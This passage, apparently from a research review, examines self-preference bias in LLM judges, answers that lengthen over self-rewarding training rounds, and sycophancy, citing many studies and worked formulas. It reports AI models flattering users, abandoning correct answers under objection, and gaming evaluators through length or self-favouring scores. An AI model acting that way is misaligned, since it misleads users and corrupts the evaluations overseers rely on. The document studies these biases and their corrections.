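Selection can't explain the large bias in Llama 2's single, unselected translations. That bias could be self-preference or general leniency towards translations from a language the model reads poorly. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrase 100 translations by a different system and score them before and after. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals. For all three models, bias rose after paraphrasing, mostly because the paraphrases were worse but the models scored them as if they were better. General leniency would not produce that change, although the test covered only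 one language pair.

### Recognition or familiarity?

A model might prefer its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared one of their own summaries with one by another model or a person. In one test the models had to choose the better summary, and in another they had to choose the one they had written.

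GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise them. But a single feature, such as wordiness, could make a summary both easier to recognise and more attractive to the judge. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not prove causation and did not control for the summaries' quality.

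The other explanation is familiarity. A text has low *perplexity* for a model if the model can easily predict each next word, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges tend to rate low-perplexity answers more highly than people do. Such a judge would favour its own answers even if it didn't recognise them as its own.

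Ansari and colleagues' results fit the idea that models favour answers that seem familiar better than the idea that they recognise their own name. The researchers had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. When the researchers showed the models' names on the answers to 200 of the questions, the gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

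*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports almost the reverse. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so no judge could favour its own wording. In blind grading on a seven-point scale, the judges initially seemed to favour their own sets by 0.18 points, after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge. The effect fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades. But describing a set as the judge's own selection, instead of another model's, raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had chosen it.

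The blind result, which Chae and colleagues take as evidence against familiarity, is weak evidence because their design removes the wording that would trigger a preference for low-perplexity text. The two label experiments also differ in that a judge shown eight model names needs to know its own name, while a judge told that a set is "your own selection" does not.

### How much survives better controls?

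A strong model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the win rate a model's answers deserve from the win rate the model gives them as judge. The deserved win rate comes from a vote by three other models, whose verdicts matched human ones on 74 of 100 test pairs. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a 52.3% win rate when the three outside models gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's alone would have wrongly suggested self-preference.

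Small models score much higher than large ones on this measure, but random judging may explain part of the gap. The Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 percentage points, and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins. If those answers should win only 10% of the time, the judge scores 40 points even though it has no preference for them.

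Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for such uncertainty. When the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its votes for its own answer do not show self-preference. On one set of instructions, the smallest Qwen model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but the control removed all of this apparent self-preference.

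Across 16 models and 9 datasets, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results were still statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. With the control applied, larger models often look more biased than small ones, the opposite of the pattern in *Beyond the Surface*.

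Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment from 2024. GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than its own inferior ones, so its self-preference reversed on these examples. The samples were small, with 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 models scores out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted from that rate how often it chose a given answer in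 both orders when both answers came from other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, the strongest self-preference of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, the strongest bias against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral.

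The baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. In a pair of other models' answers, each answer takes a turn as the given one, so the baseline depends only on how often the judge keeps the same choice when the order changes. A judge that prefers all long answers and writes long ones itself would still appear to favour itself. Four of the 20 models also did little better than chance at spotting a clearly superior answer, so their results mean little.

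Some models seem to favour their own answers even after careful controls, but no single figure describes them all. Ansari and colleagues tested the newest models and found the effect in all eight, but they measured it as disagreement with other model judges because the planned review by doctors was incomplete. A model that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do could be right.

### When every answer is the model's own

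These experiments compare a model's answers with those of other models. In a standard self-rewarding loop, every candidate is the model's own, so much of this bias has no effect. If a judge adds half a point to every answer it recognises as its own, all four candidates for a prompt gain half a point and the same pair goes into training. The 0.43-point effect of the "own" label would cancel too. The bias does matter when inflated scores reach the top of the scale, because good and excellent answers then both get a five and their scores no longer distinguish them.

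A model can score its own answers lower than other judges do and still rank them higher. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Checking only for inflated scores would miss this ranking bias, which is the bias that matters for preference pairs.

A liking for familiar text does not cancel, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others. Suppose the judge's reward is the answer's quality plus a constant *c* for being its own, plus a small bonus for probability:

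$$r_t(y) = q(y) + c + b\,\log \pi_t(y)$$

If the latest policy serves as both judge and reference model, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1+b/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

The constant *c* has dropped out. The exponent is a weaker form of the sharpening in Fu and colleagues' theory, where log-probability was the whole reward. With *b* at 0.02, an answer ten times as likely as another gets an extra 0.046 points. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.2, and for three equally good answers this gives:

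| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 49.3% | 35.4% | 15.3% |
| After 10 rounds | 67.0% | 29.3% | 3.7% |
| Original reference kept, any number of rounds | at most 41.6% | about 35% | at least 23.1% |

The policy's answers become less varied, although none was better than the others. Keeping the original reference almost stops this, as it did with length. Any feature that differs among equally good answers also varies less over time. If only length varies and its standard deviation starts at 300 characters, the standard deviation falls to about 190 after five rounds with a moving reference, while the average length stays the same.

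Differences in quality can outweigh the bonus. If answer B were just 0.1 points better than A, it would overtake A in the first round. A preference for typical answers, like a small length bias, therefore matters most when the candidates are about equally good.

None of the experiments above tests whether a judge prefers the most typical of its own answers. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Surface*, which had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. The self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Much of the measured preference therefore depended on wording, which also varies among one model's answers to the same prompt.

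### Self-preference before and after training

Researchers could also test whether self-preference grows by having each round's judge evaluate the same set of equally good answers, drawn from every round's policy and from outside models. None of the studies described here did this with a self-rewarding loop, and published measurements of this kind are hard to find. The claim that self-preference compounds through training therefore rests mainly on theory and on experiments without training.

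Other kinds of training can raise or lower self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues raised it by teaching models to recognise their own summaries, although they did not control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that the self-preference score fell from 25.6 points to 0.2. Post-training also makes a model a more competent judge, so some of the drop may come from less random voting.

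In another experiment from the same paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been post-trained, on the same collection of conversations. When the resulting models judged their own answers and each other's, their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' assistant versions. The shared training text may have made the two models' answers more alike, so that each judge had less reason to prefer its own. A self-rewarding loop trains a model on its own text instead, so this result gives little reason to expect self-preference to fade there.

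## Why do answers get longer from round to round?

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3, an increase of 42% in the first self-graded round and 64% in the second. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, attributes this growth to the judge's length bias. If the judge scores longer answers higher, the preferred answer in a pair is longer on average, and DPO then trains the model to write longer answers.

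Even a weak preference for longer answers is enough to create a length gap in the training pairs, because each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 300 characters and the correlation between length and score is only 0.3. If both follow normal distributions, the preferred answer will on average be 102 characters longer than the rejected one when the model writes two answers per prompt, 185 when it writes four and 318 when it writes sixteen. Writing more answers per prompt therefore widens the gap in length as well as the gap in quality.

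In DICE, Chen and colleagues' loop based on implicit rewards, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. In the first round, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2's judgements to decide when to stop training, which may have been a weak safeguard against growing length. If those judgements also favoured long answers, extra length would have counted as progress.

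### Where the preference for length comes from

The grading prompt probably contributes. Its second and fourth points reward coverage, and an answer can earn the fourth even if it could be slightly more concise. Only the fifth rules out extraneous material, so an answer can lose several points for leaving something out but only one for padding. The criteria alone don't make growth inevitable, though. *Meta-Rewarding* used the same five, and its answers hardly grew after it changed how the loop picked its pairs.

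Reward models, which score answers without a grading prompt, favour length too. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. Each model gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Those reward models are about two years old, and newer judges may behave differently.

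A judge can learn to prefer longer answers even from data that barely favors them. Chen and colleagues' models learned from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers graded by GPT-4, in which preferred and rejected answers are about equally long. The gap of 1,031 characters between preferred and rejected answers appeared only when the implicit reward ranked new answers that the model itself had written.

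*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a single round of training on human preferences. In its two datasets, the preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long after DPO. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length accounted for 30–46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers.

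Answers get longer partly because of the formula for the implicit reward, which adds up one log-ratio for each token. When the policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio between policy and reference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. Each extra token therefore tends to raise the score. If the average is 0.02 per token, an answer with 200 more tokens gains 4 in log-ratio, or 0.4 in implicit reward at β = 0.1. For text from another source, the expected log-ratio can be negative, which fits the difference Park and colleagues found.

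The training step may also make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. If that is right, even a perfectly fair judge would not guarantee answers of a stable length. The paper's modified loss, which reduces the influence of length on an answer's likelihood, produced answers 10–40% shorter and better results than existing methods.

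### Longer answers with a frozen judge

Answers can also lengthen when the judge is a separate model that never changes. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on answers ranked by PairRM, an existing reward model. In one round of training on other models' answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, the average answer length was 1,623 characters. The average was 2,198 when the Mistral model wrote the candidate answers itself, with the same prompts and judge.

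Shen and colleagues suspect that answers get longer partly because a model's own answers are so alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the preferred and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when the model had written both and 0.64 when they came from other models. Similar answers are hard to rank by quality, so a small bias toward longer answers decides more of the pairs. They also suspect the DPO loss, which has to push apart the probabilities of two answers that are almost equally likely under the model.

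Further rounds improved benchmark results but made answers even longer, although these runs also involved more training steps. The length problem was generally smaller with stronger starting models. PairRM stayed the same throughout, so these results fit the earlier calculation, in which a constant bias builds up because the reference model changes.

### How much progress is left at equal length?

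If the evaluator also favours length, longer answers can win more often without being better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by telling models to be either concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

They then designed a *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It comes from a regression on the evaluator's verdicts:

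$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + \phi\,\tanh(d/s) + g\big)$$

Here *a* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *g* adjusts for prompt difficulty. The number φ describes how strongly length affects the verdicts on that model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. After fitting the regression, the researchers set *d* to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

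Suppose *a* is −1, φ is 1, *g* is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.76, which raises the predicted win rate from 27% at equal length to 44%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores for concise and detailed answers ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

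Length control casts doubt on M3's place on the leaderboard. M3 had a raw win rate of 20.44%, ahead of Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long as theirs. Length control raised Claude 2's win rate from 17.2% to 28.2% and GPT-4's from 15.8% to 30.2%. It lowered the win rates of two open models by 3.5 and 4.9 points; their answers averaged 2,521 and 2,616 characters, close to M3's average. With length control, M3 would very probably have fallen behind both Claude 2 and GPT-4. M1 wrote short answers, so its win rate would probably have risen, and the doubling of the raw win rate from M1 to M3 therefore overstates the improvement.

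Chen and colleagues report both measures for two loops in which a model graded its own answers through a prompt, much as in Yuan and colleagues' method:

| Starting model | Raw win rate, start → round 2 | Length-controlled win rate, start → round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 10.71% → 17.89% | 12.69% → 14.14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.50% → 22.42% | 18.20% → 21.80% |

Controlling for length shrinks Zephyr's gain from 7.2 points to 1.5, and its length-controlled win rate fell in the second round, from 15.36% to 14.14%. Llama 3 keeps about half of its gain. Some of the progress in these loops is therefore real, but the raw win rate exaggerates it, by very different amounts for the two models.

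### Correcting the pairs or the loss

Chen and colleagues correct length when they build the preference pairs. They subtract a penalty from each answer's implicit reward *h*:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(y) = h(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

The term |*y*| is the answer's length in characters. A search over values of α finds the one that brings the average length gap between preferred and rejected answers closest to zero. This changed the gap from 1,031 characters to −21. They then trained Zephyr for one round on its own answers with no penalty, with the tuned penalty and with twice that penalty:

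| Penalty | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.37% | 13.32% |
| Tuned | 2,109 | 19.31% | 18.88% |
| Doubled | 876 | 9.08% | 14.40% |

The tuned penalty improved both win rates even though the answers became shorter. Doubling the penalty removed most of the gain, so shorter answers are not better in themselves. The method also assumes that preferred answers should be no longer than rejected ones on average, so it penalises the better answers to a set of prompts if they are longer.

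*Meta-Rewarding* leaves the scores alone and changes which answers form the pair. Its rule uses a number ρ between 0 and 1 to define a top tier and a bottom tier of scores:

$$\text{top: } s \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}), \qquad \text{bottom: } s \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the preferred answer, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Here is an invented example:

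| Answer | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.2 | 1,700 |
| C | 3.2 | 2,200 |
| D | 2.6 | 1,300 |

With ρ at 0, the loop chooses A over D, which is 1,300 characters shorter. With ρ at 0.4, the top tier starts at 3.8 and the bottom tier ends at 3.4, so the loop chooses B over C, which is a full point worse and 500 characters longer. The model still learns from a difference in score, but that difference no longer favours the longer answer.

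The researchers applied this rule to a self-rewarding loop on Llama 3 8B. The model's answers averaged 1,943 characters at the start and 1,983, 1,940, 1,967 and 2,005 after rounds one to four, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%. In the full Meta-Rewarding method, which also trains the model's judging, average lengths stayed between 1,949 and 2,064.

To see what the rule contributed, they repeated the fourth round of the simpler loop with other settings:

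| Fourth round | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (no length control) | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.33% | 32.90% |

Without the rule, answers grew by 96 characters in that round, or about 5%. With the full method, they grew by 148, to 2,212. Both increases are far smaller than those in Yuan and colleagues' loop, but the starting model here was newer than theirs and already wrote nearly 2,000 characters per answer. The comparison also covers only one round, after three with length control, so we can't tell how long answers would have become without the rule from the start.

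Park and colleagues instead put the correction into the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Suppose α is 0.01 per token and both implicit rewards are zero. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pull on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the pull rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

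On a set of conversations from Anthropic, standard DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the correction, length barely changed and the win rate rose throughout two passes. The final model won more often than the standard version, with answers about half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias towards longer answers should have favoured the standard version.

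Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, compared several corrections over four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Training | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial DPO, before the four rounds | 1,409 | 9.93% |
| Implicit rewards | 2,412 | 14.23% |
| Outside reward model | 1,709 | 13.13% |
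| Outside reward model, length penalty | 1,689 | 12.19% |
| Outside reward model, length-regularised DPO | 1,613 | 13.07% |
| Preference feature preservation | 1,187 | 15.24% |

Answers grew 71% longer in the loop that used the model's own implicit rewards and 21% longer in the loop that used an outside reward model. The two standard corrections shortened answers only a little, but Kim and colleagues chose the corrections' settings for performance, so a stronger penalty might have shortened answers more.

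Preference feature preservation has no length penalty. GPT-4o infers which qualities decided each preference in the original data, such as clarity, conciseness or a particular tone. A classifier then assigns these qualities to new prompts in the same proportions as in that data, and the model being trained receives them as written instructions. Conciseness therefore remains one of the goals in every round.

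This method also uses implicit rewards, so the best comparison is with the loop whose answers reached 2,412 characters. Part of the difference existed before the first round, because the initial model trained with such instructions averaged only 1,135 characters per answer. Its answers grew by about 5% over the four rounds. But the method relies on GPT-4o, so the loop no longer depends only on the model's own judgment.

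### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may contain a necessary explanation or cover a case that a shorter one omits. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information in an answer. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer three times, the longer version's win rate against the original was below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost.

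People liked detail too. Hu and colleagues had human raters compare concise and detailed GPT-4 answers with the benchmark's usual answers:

| Answers | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 15.96% | 35.16% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 65.83% | 54.13% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human verdicts in both cases, so a fall in the score after length control can reflect the loss of useful detail as well as the removal of padding. This doesn't make length control wrong, because it estimates what would happen at equal length, while the raters compared answers of different lengths and may have had a length bias of their own.

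Even length-controlled win rates depend somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the target length of its answers changed.

Hu and colleagues therefore compared answers within the same range of lengths, using reference answers written to fit each range. They tested the Tülu 2 models before and after one round of DPO, which had lengthened their answers by roughly 40%. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 4.7 points on the ordinary benchmark and 3.2 at matched length, while the 70-billion-parameter model's rose by 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement was thus not due to length alone. However, these models did not grade their own answers, and the Zephyr loop kept much less of its gain under length control.

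Not every loop produces longer answers. In the *Meta-Rewarding* test with ρ at 0.3, the average answer length fell from 1,967 to 1,806 characters in one round. In other loops, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter over time.

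## Does flattery grow in the same way?

Flattery can grow from round to round the same way length does, if the judge tends to score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Almost nothing is known about whether this happens in self-rewarding loops. In ordinary training, flattery rises at some stages and falls at others, depending on the model and the test.

### How researchers test for flattery

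Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Four widely used tests come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023):

1. The user says they like or dislike a poem, an argument or a solution to a problem, and the researchers check whether the model's feedback changes.
2. The model answers a question correctly, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
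3. The user adds a tentative guess to a question.
4. The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants, all now old, and found that they were consistently sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and a wrong guess from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

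Flattery is harder to track than length. A program can count the characters in any answer, but flattery only shows up when the user has revealed a view or a wish, and most tests also require knowing whether the user is right.

### How a slight preference for agreement becomes a strong one

The claim that preference data reward agreement also comes from Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data, had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

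*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how optimisation can turn a small bias like this into a large one. The theory goes first from comparisons to a reward, then from the reward to a policy.

The first step depends only on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let *P* be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. The bias for a prompt is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

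$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the reward model fits the labellers' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get an average reward *B* higher than correcting ones. *B* is 0.08 if labellers prefer the agreeing answer 52% of the time in every mixed pair. If the fit is imperfect, the theory guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only when *B* is larger than an error term.

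Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of them beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but *B* is about −0.09 because the heavy losses outweigh the narrow wins.

The second step uses the same ideal policy as the length example. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree with the false belief under the reference model. *M*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over agreeing answers, and *M*₀ is the same average over correcting answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different.) Training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

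$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. If answers can agree to different degrees, average agreement rises exactly when agreement and *e*^(*r*/β) have a positive covariance under the reference model. When the penalty is strong, so the policy moves only slightly, we can just compare the average rewards of the two groups.

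Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.08 higher than every correction. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement increase by a factor of *e*^0.8, or about 2.2, so a labelling bias of 52 to 48 raises the agreement rate from 30% to 49%. If the model had started at 1%, the rate would have risen to only 2.2%, so one such optimisation has little effect on a model that already corrects the user almost every time.

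### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 factual answers, and had public reward models score them. The factual answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the supportive answers did on roughly 30–40%.

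Tone may account for some of that advantage. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or for how encouraging the answers sounded.

They then divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement. A different model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of answers per prompt increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward model's average preference can therefore hide growing flattery on some kinds of prompt.

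Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}$$

In the example, λ is 0.08, which cancels the bias and keeps agreement at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. A single penalty for all prompts can achieve the same on average.

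The correction requires a detector that recognises both stated and implied agreement, and training prompts on which the developers know the user is wrong. A policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several answers.

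### From one optimisation to several rounds

The theorem covers one optimisation against one learned reward. Extending it to multiple rounds requires knowing which reference model each round uses and how the judge's preference for agreement changes between rounds.

If the preference stays at 0.08 and the newest policy becomes the reference each round, agreement in the example rises from 30% to 49%, 68%, 83%, 91% and 96% over five rounds. If the original model remains the reference, agreement rises to 49% in the first round and stays there. The calculation is the same as for length, except that agreement cannot exceed 100%.

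Agreement can also rise at first and then fall, even with the same judge. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3. On average the judge favours agreement, by 1 to 0.3. With β at 2 and a moving reference, this gives:

| Round | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Start | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 16% |
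| 4 | 7% |

In the first round, the many poor corrections lose to answers that agree with the user. After that, excellent corrections are common enough to win. So an increase in flattery in one round is not enough to predict what will happen in the next.

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge's preference can also change. Flattery's growth would speed up if learning to agree with users also made the model score agreement higher, but Shapira and colleagues' proof does not imply that this happens.

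A model judge may also start with less bias than a human one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the better answer, since that person may share the answer's mistake. They think their results support using feedback from written rules or models. Papadatos and Freedman found some evidence for this with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on preferences generated by a language model. The feedback chosen by its scores became less sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. However, they note that the language model that generated the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy.

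The grading instructions also affect how well flattery scores. None of the five points in Yuan and colleagues' prompt explicitly covers whether an answer is true, so a useful-sounding answer that accepts a user's mistake could score well. Sharma and colleagues made the preference model behind Claude 2 less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to check individual criteria. A model is shown pairs of answers, one more sycophantic than the other, and picks the one that a judge who strongly prioritised a given value would choose.

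### Which stages of training raise it?

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five open families, ranging from base models to released assistants. They conclude that the word "sycophancy" is used for two behaviours with different origins.

The first form of flattery is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking.

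Yao and colleagues measured deference by separating a claim's influence from the model's firmness, which is how strongly it favors the right answer over the suggested one before seeing the claim. A claim that reduces this lead by 2 in log-odds changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models, even though the claim influenced them as much or more. If a model changes its answers less often over successive rounds of training, it could likewise be becoming more certain without becoming less deferential.

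The second behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did when the answers were equally firmly held. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

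The effect of preference training differed between model families. In Tülu 3, the version after supervised fine-tuning gave way to the user most often, and DPO reduced how often this happened. In OLMo 2, the models gave way more often at every stage from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to the final model. When the user's reply named another answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

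*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives stage-by-stage figures for three models. The first test counts correct answers that the model abandons after up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures agreement with users' opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third checks personal advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing.

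| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
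| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was there before this training began. Preferences may still have caused some of that earlier sycophancy, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other models that had been through preference training.

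Another study of OLMo 3 7B found a much larger effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the model once after each correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The model abandoned its answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The results may disagree because the tests differ a great deal. The other test used repeated rebuttals, under which the model already abandoned 60.5% of its answers, so that test may be less sensitive to an increase in how often the model yields to a single objection.

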